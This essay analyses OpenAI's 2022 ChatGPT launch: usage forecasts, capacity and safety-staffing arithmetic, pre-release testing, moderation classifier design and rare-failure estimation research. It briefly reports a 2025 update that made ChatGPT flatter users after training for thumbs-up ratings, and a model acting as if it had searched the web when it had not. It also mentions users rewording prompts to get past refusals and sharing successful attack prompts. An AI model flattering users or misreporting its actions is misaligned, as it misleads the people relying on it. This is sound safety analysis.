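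Staff kept forecasting too low even when they had real data. Mayne recalled that Altman told everyone at the company's Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. Mayne thought the whole room felt the same way. According to Similarweb, daily visitors more than doubled between December and January. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

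### How uncertain the forecast should have been

The forecasting error was forgivable because few launches grow this fast, and those that do usually have help. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 10 million downloads in seven days, and that Instagram's Android version passed a million users within a day. But Pokémon GO had months of publicity, and Instagram was already popular on iPhones. Korzekwa could not find any news articles mentioning ChatGPT before it launched. A central guess in the tens of thousands was reasonable for an unadvertised demo from a research laboratory, though treating a million users as out of the question is harder to defend.

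Suppose, for example, that a forecaster's median is 30,000 users, meaning that the true number is equally likely to fall above or below it. Suppose also that the uncertainty is lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that the true number is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. This shape suits sign-ups because users bring in other users. If every user recruits 1.2 more, the tenth round of recruits is about six times the size of the original group, but if every user recruits 1.7 more, it is about 200 times the size. A modest error about how readily people will share something can therefore produce a thirtyfold error in the total, about the gap between 30,000 and a million.

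The forecaster must also choose the spread. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true number lies between 10,000 and 90,000. If it is a factor of 10, that range widens to between 3,000 and 300,000. The chance of reaching a million depends on how many standard deviations a million lies above 30,000, which is the logarithm of 1,000,000/30,000 divided by the logarithm of the factor. This is about 3.2 for a factor of 3 and about 1.5 for a factor of 10.

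| One standard deviation | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance of a million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 120,000 | 390,000 | 0.07% |
| Factor of 5 | 240,000 | 1.3 million | 1.5% |
| Factor of 10 | 570,000 | 6.4 million | 6% |

All three forecasters would have given the same answer in the Slack poll. The first would have put the chance of a million users at about one in 1,400 and ignored it. The last would have put it at about one in 16, and few people would launch a service with that chance of being overloaded and no plan for it.

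The spread of guesses in the poll was a poor measure of the forecast's uncertainty, because it only showed how much colleagues disagreed with each other. They had all seen the same flat demonstration and heard about the same 50 testers, so they could easily agree and still all be wrong. If two thirds of the guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, one standard deviation was a factor of only about 2.2. Treating that as the real uncertainty would have made a million users roughly a one-in-a-million event.

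DALL·E 2, the most similar product, offered a simple way to widen the forecast. Suppose someone was 90% sure that ChatGPT would do about as well as the poll suggested, with the narrow factor of 3, but gave a 10% chance that the public would respond as it had to DALL·E 2, with a median of a million users. The overall chance of reaching a million would then be about 5%.

The result is much stronger evidence against a narrow spread than against a low median. Both forecasts have a median of 30,000 users, but reaching a million is about 90 times more likely under the factor-of-10 forecast than under the factor-of-3 forecast.

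### How much capacity to plan for

A forecast with a spread still doesn't tell a company how much to prepare. For that, planners can use the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit too many. An extra unit is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by Cu, is greater than the chance of not needing it, multiplied by Co. The two sides balance when the chance that demand stays within capacity equals

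Cu / (Cu + Co).

The seller should plan for median demand if running short and overbuying are equally costly, and for the 90th percentile of demand if running short is nine times as costly.

Hao's figure for the servers looks quite sensible by this rule. Capacity for 100,000 users is at about the 86th percentile of the narrow forecast, which would be right if turning one user away was about six times as bad for OpenAI as keeping capacity for one user idle. On the wide forecast it is at the 70th percentile, which fits a ratio of a little over two. Both ratios are plausible for a free demo, because a person who gets an error page can come back the next day, while researchers can't use computing power reserved for ChatGPT. Whoever set the figure also planned for at least twice as many users as most people in the Slack poll expected. Planning for 100,000 users was not necessarily a bad decision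 just because the servers soon ran short.

Safety staffing is different because users still get answers when reviewers and investigators run short, but nobody checks the harmful ones for patterns, and some of the damage can't be undone. Having too many reviewers mostly costs wages, and they can spend slack time testing the model or improving the filters. If a shortage is 19 times as bad as a surplus, the rule is to staff for the 95th percentile, which is about 180,000 users on the narrow forecast and 1.3 million on the wide one. A planner with the same median as everybody else at OpenAI could therefore have staffed for the actual launch week by using the wide forecast.

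The ratio of 19 is invented, and someone who thinks a chatbot's bad answers are mostly harmless would choose a much lower one. The rule also counts every uncovered user equally, which is wrong if most users come to no harm and a handful come to serious harm. Its other main assumption, that the planner orders once and can't reorder, fits staff better than servers. A company can often rent more machines within days, but it needs weeks or months to hire and train people who can judge whether an account is being abused. A planner should therefore have more of a resource ready at the start if it takes longer to expand.

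The two plans are also connected, because a server shortage limits how many people can misuse the model or be misled by it. If OpenAI had kept capacity fixed at 100,000 users, its safety staff would never have had to deal with a million. But the company rapidly added servers to meet demand, and each addition gave the same reviewers more people to watch. To keep review in step with use, it would have had to add servers only as fast as it could add reviewers, and turn people away in the meantime.

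## Deciding how much safety testing is enough

Before a company has users to monitor or block, it can test its model, estimate how often the model will do harm, and train away some of the faults. OpenAI did much of its adversarial testing of ChatGPT in the two weeks before launch. It otherwise relied on what it already knew about GPT-3.5.

### What OpenAI tested

Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Groups outside the company did the same, and trusted users in an early-access programme sent feedback. Schulman said beta testers had been trying earlier versions for a few months and liked them. His biggest concern was that the model made things up. The team compared it with OpenAI's other models in what he called "limited evaluations". ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and a bit safer, so they launched it. Neither man gave the number of prompts,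 named the outside groups or described a result that would have stopped the launch.

Heaven concluded that the team prepared for this release as it had for earlier ones, because it felt that the safety standard it had set for those models was high enough. This seems to conflict with the two weeks of red-teaming that Kim described to The Verge. The two accounts are compatible if Heaven meant the standard and Kim meant the work of meeting it, since a team might have to cancel Thanksgiving even to meet a standard it had set earlier. Leike also called the red-teaming "additional", so Heaven can hardly have meant that OpenAI did no extra testing.

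Schulman's account of months of beta testing is hard to reconcile with Kim's memory that the system's vulnerabilities were still untested. The likely explanation is that the beta testers used the chatbot for ordinary purposes, and few people seriously tried to break it until the executives had ordered a launch. Anyone who found a serious problem by then would have been arguing against a date that management had already chosen.

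Leike's "everybody" is also hard to reconcile with The Atlantic's report, in the passage Willison quoted, that some employees in safety functions did not realise ChatGPT had launched. He may have been exaggerating, or staff may have tested the model without knowing it would be released to the public within days. If they didn't know, they had little reason to try the questions a schoolchild or a worried patient might ask.

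### What OpenAI published

ChatGPT almost certainly had no system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's later models usually came with one. In the launch post, OpenAI credited its training with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but it gave no figures and didn't link to a test report. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company had used outside red-teamers for its frontier models since DALL·E 2 in 2022, but the earliest system card the paper cites for that work is GPT-4's.

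GPT-4 received far more testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. They worked in several rounds, testing new versions as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI also built automated tests that prompted the model for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then used classifiers and human reviewers to measure how often the model complied. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI still warned that the card was not comprehensive.

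GPT-4 needed more testing than ChatGPT because it was a stronger model and no similar model was already in public use. OpenAI spent six months on safety work partly to avoid speeding up a race between AI companies. Some of the testing still came late. OpenAI had tested similar versions earlier, but it ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

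When OpenAI's executives ordered ChatGPT's release in mid-November, the company had already been testing GPT-4 with outside experts for three months, so it knew how to run such a programme and was paying for one. Concentrating that effort on GPT-4, the more capable model, was sensible if ChatGPT would have a few tens of thousands of users, but much less so if it would have millions.

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the release date and publicity would affect the race among AI developers. The only forecasts anyone has described for ChatGPT are a Slack poll and a betting pool. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that "recent deployments" had shown that keeping publicity low-key has limited effect when a system offers something new and accessible. It didn't name those deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

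### The argument that ChatGPT added no new risk

OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT after limited testing, as Agarwal and Schulman later explained it, went roughly as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 was already public and safe enough.
2. ChatGPT was no worse than GPT-3.5.
3. Releasing ChatGPT would therefore add little risk.

Agarwal told Heaven that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". Testing had turned up only familiar faults, so the release "felt fine" to her "as a research preview".

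The claim that GPT-3.5 was already public is true of the underlying model but less true of the training that taught ChatGPT to refuse requests. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had trained an earlier model, davinci-002, to imitate good answers, and had used full reinforcement learning from human feedback for davinci-003. Developers had had access to davinci-003 for two days when ChatGPT launched. The newer training probably made ChatGPT safer than earlier models, but OpenAI could not establish that from months of experience with those models.

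Whether GPT-3.5 was "safe enough" depends on who was using it and for what. OpenAI had formed its judgement while developers were using the models under the API's controls. In the formal tests, Ouyang and colleagues likewise evaluated InstructGPT mainly on prompts from API customers whose data they had kept out of the training set. Those prompts are a fair test of whether a model will satisfy new customers, but a poor guide to what teenagers will type into a free chatbot. In March 2022, OpenAI itself reported limitations in existing evaluations of language models.

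GPT-3.5's later test scores weren't reassuring either. On a standard set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, OpenAI found that GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time, compared with 0.73% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. These figures suggest that "safe enough" meant acceptable to the customers of the time, though OpenAI published them to show how good GPT-4 was, and completing a web fragment is not much like chatting.

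The evidence that ChatGPT was no worse than GPT-3.5 is thin, though the claim is probably right. Finding only familiar kinds of bad output doesn't show that they are equally common in both models. A small test can also easily get the comparison wrong. Suppose testers gave each model 500 different prompts, and GPT-3.5 failed on 5% of them and ChatGPT on 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3.6 percentage points better for ChatGPT to about 1.6 points worse. Giving both models the same prompts would narrow the interval somewhat. "A bit more factual and safe" could describe a result like this one or a much more certain one, and OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to tell which.

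The conclusion would not follow even if both claims about the models were right. Agarwal and Schulman were comparing the models answer by answer, but the number of people harmed also depends on how many answers people receive. If ChatGPT failed half as often as GPT-3.5 but people used it 20 times as much, it would produce 10 times as many failures.

ChatGPT's users were also less able to protect themselves from made-up answers. Turley told The Verge that early adopters were comfortable with the chatbot's limitations and knew to double-check it, but that most people are not engineers and should not have to be. OpenAI later pointed out that false statements can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who have found it reliable on familiar subjects stop checking it on unfamiliar ones. So a chatbot that is slightly more factual than its predecessor is not necessarily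 safer if its users are more trusting.

The chat interface also made failures easier to reach. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that rewording a prompt or resubmitting it could change the answer. In a chat window, someone who gets a refusal can do either in a few seconds.

OpenAI's argument holds for people who were determined to misuse a language model and had the skill to do it. They could already open an account and ask for much the same things in the Playground, so ChatGPT gave them little that was new. But the argument doesn't cover people who would never have signed up for a developer platform, and they were the audience OpenAI was trying to reach.

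Schulman's standard for release was also entirely relative. Other language models were already available, so he thought ChatGPT should be "good to go" as long as it was better than them on factuality and safety. A company that applies this test to each new model never has to decide how much harm is acceptable in total. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), for another "research preview", still made a similar comparison, reporting no significant increase in risk over existing models. But by then OpenAI was running extensive safety evaluations before release and publishing an account of them.

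### How many clean tests would be enough

Suppose testers give a model n prompts, drawn at random from the questions that users will really ask, and never see a particular serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is very nearly

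p = 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if testers try 3,000 prompts and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Even a rate that low can produce many failures if users send enough messages. The table assumes that each user sends ten messages.

| Users | Messages | Possible failures after 3,000 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to keep the limit at 300 |
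|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 300,000 | Up to 300 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | Up to 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 10 million | Up to 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 million | 300 million | Up to 300,000 | 3 million |

The 3,000 prompts and the ten messages are invented, and the failure counts are upper limits, so the true number could be zero. But the proportions are the same whatever the starting figures. If a test is adequate for 30,000 users, a million users could still encounter 33 times as many failures, and the company would need to test 33 times as many prompts without a failure to return to the original limit.

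For mild failures, it is reasonable to object to holding the limit at 300. A chatbot with a million users also does about 33 times as much good, so if the balance of benefit and harm is acceptable for each user in a small launch, it should be acceptable in a large one. Even so, a larger audience makes testing more worthwhile. Finding and fixing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 messages takes the same work in both launches, but it prevents 300 failures in the small one and 10,000 in the large one.

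A company deciding how much to test should therefore look at the mean of its usage forecast rather than the median. The two forecasters described earlier both give a median of 30,000 users, with lognormal uncertainty. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3 for the first forecaster, the mean is about 55,000. If it is a factor of 10 for the second, the mean is about 425,000, because the small chance of an enormous audience raises the mean so much. The second forecaster would value a given safety fix nearly eight times as highly as the first, without predicting that ChatGPT would be a hit.

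Testing for a million users would not have taken an unreasonable amount of work. At a minute per answer, people could read 3,000 answers in 50 hours and 100,000 in about 1,670 hours, which is two weeks' work for 21 people. The ChatGPT team was smaller than that, but OpenAI had over 300 employees and a moderation classifier that could have set aside most of the harmless answers. Nobody has described OpenAI making such a calculation. It would have been harder to find 100,000 prompts that resembled what the public was going to ask than to read the answers.

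### Why test prompts differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of future use. Before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had developers' prompts, its beta testers' conversations and any prompts its staff could think of, but it had no conversations between the public and a general-purpose chatbot to sample from.

Such a sample can miss failures in other languages, because finding none in English gives no statistical guarantee about another language. According to The Verge, users in Japan flooded the servers and crashed the site within hours of the launch. Four months later, OpenAI wrote that it had designed and tested its safety measures for GPT-4 mostly in English and from an American point of view, and that its outside experts tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. If that was true after six months of preparation for GPT-4, the two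 weeks before ChatGPT's launch probably included little testing in Japanese.

Testing each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without using any tricks. When the researchers took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on the single-answer test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A large public can collectively ask the same question 10,000 times, even if few people would do so alone.

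Hostile users' prompts are the least like a random sample, because these users look for failures on purpose. They change prompts that don't work and may post the successful ones for others to copy. Suppose 1% of a million users are trying to break the model, each makes 50 attempts, and 2% of the attempts succeed. They would cause 10,000 failures, as many as the table allows for the entire audience. If thousands of people then copy the best prompt, the success rate rises after launch, and no pre-launch test could have measured that increase.

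Red-teamers imitate this behaviour, which makes them better than random sampling at finding serious faults. But for the same reason, their results don't measure how often the model will fail in public use. Ordinary users will meet failures far less often than a tester who breaks the model on every fifth attempt. And even if 20 testers fail to break it in two weeks, one of a million people with more time may still succeed.

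### The case for learning by deployment

Leike, Schulman and Turley would reply that all this shows why OpenAI had to release the model. "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it," Schulman told Heaven. Leike said that the real safety problems of these systems are very hard to anticipate before people use them, so OpenAI put much of its emphasis on monitoring and reacting. He added that this was no excuse for ignoring problems that staff could foresee. On OpenAI's podcast, Turley said that deliberating "in a vacuum" was no substitute for putting a product in front of people. Because of the feedback the team received, he was glad it had not taken two more weeks to train a better model. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

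They have good evidence for this. Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and that the team might have collected its training data differently had it known. More red-teaming for malware and hate speech would probably not have revealed that interest in politics. To make GPT-4 more truthful, OpenAI also trained it partly on real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding made-up facts about the world. Some of that gain must have come from GPT-4 being a better model, and its system card gives no separate figure for the contribution of the ChatGPT data.

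Learning by deployment works well for faults that are frequent, visible and reversible. Long-winded answers are a good example, because almost every user gets them, anyone can recognise them, and they do little harm before the company fixes the problem. Needless refusals and political bias are similar, although readers have more trouble noticing bias they share.

Relying on user reports works badly for rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 messages, 30,000 users sending ten messages each will encounter it about 300 times. If one person in 100 reports it, the company will get about three reports. A fault that occurs once in a million messages would affect about ten people among a million users sending ten messages each, and at the same reporting rate the company would have only about a 10% chance of hearing about it.

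Some faults are common but go unreported. A patient who believes a false medical answer has no reason to report it. Someone who wanted code for stealing credit card numbers and got it will not press the thumbs-down button. A company can search its logs for such cases, but it has to know roughly what to look for.

Other harms are irreversible. Turley described OpenAI moving from treating releases like hardware, which is rarely released and has to be right, to treating them like software, which it can update often and roll back. A rollback may protect later users, but it does not undo what the model has already told people, for example if it encouraged a user to harm himself.

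A later incident, discussed on the same OpenAI podcast, shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. A 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly. Only a small fraction of heavy users flagged the problem, and most people did not notice it. OpenAI responded within days, which is fast by the standards of most industries. But it had caused the problem partly by training the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, so the user feedback had been misleading.

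In the example above, 30,000 users produce 300 instances of a fault, which is plenty for a company to recognise it. A million users would produce 10,000 instances, but the company would learn very little from the extra 9,700. The larger audience is mainly useful for discovering rarer problems, which feedback is least likely to reveal. Leike, Schulman and Turley therefore make a strong case for a public release of about the size that staff expected. Their argument is a weaker defence of what happened, because OpenAI had not limited the release to that size.

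### Estimating rare failures before release

Researchers have since developed better ways to estimate how a model will fail at scale. Leike, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote one of the studies, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It started from the problem that ChatGPT had posed, which is that a model can behave safely in a small beta test and still give dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests.

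Their method estimates, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 looks harmless in an ordinary test, but here it counts as a warning. The researchers convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the prompts with the highest scores. Among those, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line,

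log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. When it was used to forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough would still be useful to a developer whose only other evidence is a test that found no failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. The table goes from 3,000 prompts to ten million messages, a factor of about 3,300, which is beyond the range they checked. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and warned that adversaries may adapt.

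Sampling each prompt thousands of times is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version writes answer x, p(x) is the probability that the original does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

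(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

A harmful answer that the original model would hardly ever write therefore counts for very little. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only show that the rate was below 6 in 1,000. The method applies to one question at a time, so testers still have to choose the questions. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with part of that choice, namely which prompts to sample repeatedly on a fixed budget.

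OpenAI has tackled the mismatch between tests and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared how often the model misbehaved in these replies with how often it did so after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four GPT-5-series releases, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web.

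One result from Williams and colleagues partly supports OpenAI's reasoning in 2022. They compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation was no more accurate on average, so the assumption is a respectable basis for a forecast. But it did worse than the simulation for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. GPT-5.4's users also resembled the previous model's, since both groups were using ChatGPT, whereas in November 2022 the product and its audience were both new.

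OpenAI could not have run this simulation properly before ChatGPT existed, because it had no ChatGPT conversations to replay. It could have tried a rough version with prompts from the Playground. Williams and colleagues found that an imperfect substitute still helps. When they replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

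Even a perfect replay can miss a rare failure if it includes too few conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is a little under 10%. They recommend separate tests designed to find failures this rare and serious. OpenAI's outside experts were already doing such testing on GPT-4 when ChatGPT launched.

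## Sizing the safety staff and the moderation system

Even thorough testing misses some failures, so OpenAI also had to catch them once people were using ChatGPT. It had a small trust and safety team and an automatic moderation classifier to do this. Unlike the team, the classifier could handle a million users almost as easily as 30,000.

### The team and what it did

The usual figure for the team is about a dozen people, but it is poorly sourced. It comes from Intelligibberish (2026), a website whose summary of Karen Hao's book puts the team at "barely a dozen" when ChatGPT took off. The summary is hostile to OpenAI and dismisses its safety work as theatre, so it may understate the number. The Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel calls the trust and safety staff "already small", which could mean a dozen people, but also 20 or 30.

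A dozen people is 3% to 4% of a company of 300 to 375. That share leaves out many people who worked on safety in other teams, including Leike's alignment team and the researchers who built the classifier. OpenAI credited 87 people in the launch post, and three of them (Agarwal, Teddy Lee and Lilian Weng) had co-written the company's paper on moderation. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, is not on the list. His absence fits The Atlantic's report that some safety staff did not know about the launch, though the list may only name those who built the model and its interface.

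Willner had previously run community policy at Facebook and Airbnb, where he built the teams that wrote the rules for users, according to Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, the notes to a podcast interview. The institute is an association of people who work on online abuse. Its co-founder Sahar Massachi, who joined the interview, described the job in Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* as including both large questions about how AI should behave and urgent chores, such as keeping nudity out of DALL·E's images on launch day. Massachi came away thinking that the work was more about people who behave badly than about particular pieces of text.

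A small team could handle abuse on the API reasonably well, because one decision about a developer might cover thousands of that developer's users. Developers who wanted to keep their access also had a reason to police their own users. On ChatGPT, OpenAI had to deal with every abusive account itself.

### How the moderation classifier works

OpenAI had also expected developers to do much of the moderation. In August 2022 it released the Moderation endpoint, which scores text for harmful content. SiliconANGLE (2022) covered the release on 10 August. OpenAI offered the endpoint free for text generated through its API, and said in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that it would make products less likely to say the wrong thing "even when deployed to users at-scale". Sixteen weeks later OpenAI was using it on ChatGPT.

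Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* how they built the classifier from a small GPT model. They replaced the model's final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with eight small networks that each score the text for one kind of content. Five cover the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover severe cases, namely sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The public version did not yet include harassment.

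These categories cover only part of what OpenAI prohibited. The classifier did not screen for malware, spam or political campaigning. It also could not check whether a statement was true, so it could not filter out made-up answers.

Harmful text is rare, which makes it hard to collect enough examples for training. The researchers could expect about two of 2,000 randomly chosen API texts to involve self-harm. They began with public datasets and had GPT-3 write artificial examples. They then took random text from API traffic, masked personal details and ran the current version of the classifier over it. For human labelling, they picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They trained a new version on the labelled texts and repeated the process. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesired in at least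 one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen purely at random.

Markov and colleagues judged the classifier by its precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful texts that it flags). They combined the two into a single score, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful texts in the sample. The table compares how two versions scored on API traffic. One was trained on about 90,000 public examples, and the other was trained on those plus 69,000 artificial examples and 60,000 labelled API texts.

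| Category | Share of random API texts | Score with public data only | Score with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.17 | 0.44 |

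A classifier works better when it is trained on examples of the traffic it will monitor. For self-harm, artificial examples alone raised the score only from 0.06 to 0.09, and nearly all of the improvement came after the researchers added real API text. ChatGPT had no public traffic yet, and its format was different. API texts were often long and included worked examples for the model to copy, while ChatGPT's users typed messages in a conversation. The classifier was therefore probably less accurate on ChatGPT at first than the right-hand column indicates. The size of the difference is hard to estimate, because chat messages may still resemble API text more than tweets or Wikipedia comments do.

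The researchers also knew of particular weaknesses in the classifier. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To teach the classifier that a group's name is not hateful in itself, they wrote sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. This helped, but the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. The classifier also handled misspellings badly, including words with spaces between the letters. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not yet rigorously evaluated the classifier on those languages, though Japanese users would be among the first to use ChatGPT in large numbers.

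### Thresholds, warnings and blocks

The system acts on a message only when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million messages encourage or graphically describe self-harm, which is close to the rate on the API. A low threshold might catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless messages. It would then flag 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 false alarms for every real case. A higher threshold might catch 60% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 0.05% of the harmless ones. That would cut the false alarms to about 500, but the system would miss 400 harmful messages.

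In the launch post, OpenAI said it was using the Moderation API to "warn or block" certain kinds of unsafe content. Warnings can have a lower threshold than blocks, because a false alarm only annoys the user briefly, while a mistaken block deprives them of an answer. Both are automatic, so they need no extra staff as the audience grows.

A determined user can ignore a warning or reword a blocked message. OpenAI also cannot tell from a single message whether a novelist, a frightened teenager or a stalker wrote it, so staff have to spend time reviewing the account.

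### The labellers in Kenya

Some of the human labels came from workers in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 with the outsourcing firm Sama in late 2021. About three dozen people read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. OpenAI confirmed that their labels contributed to a detection tool that it later built into ChatGPT. This tool was probably the classifier in the 2022 paper.

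All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time, and also disputed the pay and workload figures. Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's vendors gave labellers mental health support and let them opt out. The interviews suggest this support was much less effective than described. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project to collect violent and sexual images.

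### How many reviewers a launch needs

Suppose that each user sends ten messages a day, the classifier flags 0.1% of them, and a person spends two minutes checking each flag. If a reviewer spends seven hours a day on this, the number of reviewers needed is

users × 10 × 0.001 × 2 / (7 × 60),

or one for every 21,000 users. The last column of the table uses a flag rate of 3.4%, the share of random API texts that labellers marked as undesired.

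| Daily users | Flags a day at 0.1% | Reviewers at 0.1% | Reviewers at 3.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 300 | 2 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 162 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 48 | 1,620 |

At the 0.1% rate, a dozen people who did nothing else could cover about 250,000 users. That is more than twice the highest bet in the staff pool, but a million users would require four times as many people. The dozen also had to write rules and look after the API and DALL·E, so their real capacity was lower.

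The comparison depends heavily, though, on how many of the million people who signed up used ChatGPT each day. If about 15% of them wrote on a given day, roughly the share that later traffic figures imply, OpenAI would have needed only seven or eight reviewers, and a dozen might have been enough.

The flag rate could easily reverse that answer. At 3.4%, even 30,000 users would have required a staff four times the size of the whole team. That rate overstates how much people would need to check, since nearly half of it is sexual content, and much of that was probably adult fiction. A company could reserve human review for threats, self-harm and material involving minors, which made up about 0.36% of API texts if no text fell into more than one of these categories. That would still take five or six reviewers for 30,000 users and about 170 for a million. At either scale, OpenAI could not have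 had a person review every serious case without drawing heavily on its small team, so it would have had to leave most decisions to software.

OpenAI could have afforded more reviewers. At the rate it paid Sama, the 333 hours of daily review for a million users would have cost about $4,200 a day, or $1.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the loss the company expected for 2022. The rate was low partly because the workers earned so little, but even at five times that rate, review would have cost much less than computing. Finding the right people would have been harder, because judging accounts takes more skill than labelling passages.

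### What gave way after the launch

In the months after launch, safety staff taught ChatGPT to refuse more kinds of abusive requests. But according to The Atlantic, they struggled to build a function that would automatically ban users who repeatedly abused ChatGPT. Without automatic bans, a small team has to deal with every repeat offender by hand, and that work grows with the number of users.

The urgent problem in spring 2023 was fraud. OpenAI had opened the models behind ChatGPT to developers in March, and The Atlantic reported that people were creating API accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that came with each. Managers moved trust and safety staff from other kinds of abuse to fraud. This made sense because the fraud was costing money and anyone who could keep opening accounts could also get around a ban. But it left fewer people to handle other abuse, and some employees developed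 mental health problems under the strain.

OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about how much the company should grow. Hao reports in her book that Altman wanted to hire about 100 people, other executives wanted about 500, and they settled on 250 to 300. There is a reasonable case for the lean company Altman preferred, since a firm that grows too quickly hires people faster than it can train them. OpenAI ended up growing by more than the executives had agreed, and by November 2023 it had around 770 employees, roughly 400 more than at launch.

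Those numbers were for the whole company. If trust and safety had kept its share of 3% to 4%, Altman's plan would have given it 3 or 4 new people, the compromise 8 to 12, and the largest plan 16 to 20. To hire 48 reviewers under any of these plans, OpenAI would have had to give safety a much larger share of the new jobs. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI hired hundreds of people to expand its products.

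### Whether the forecast set the staffing level

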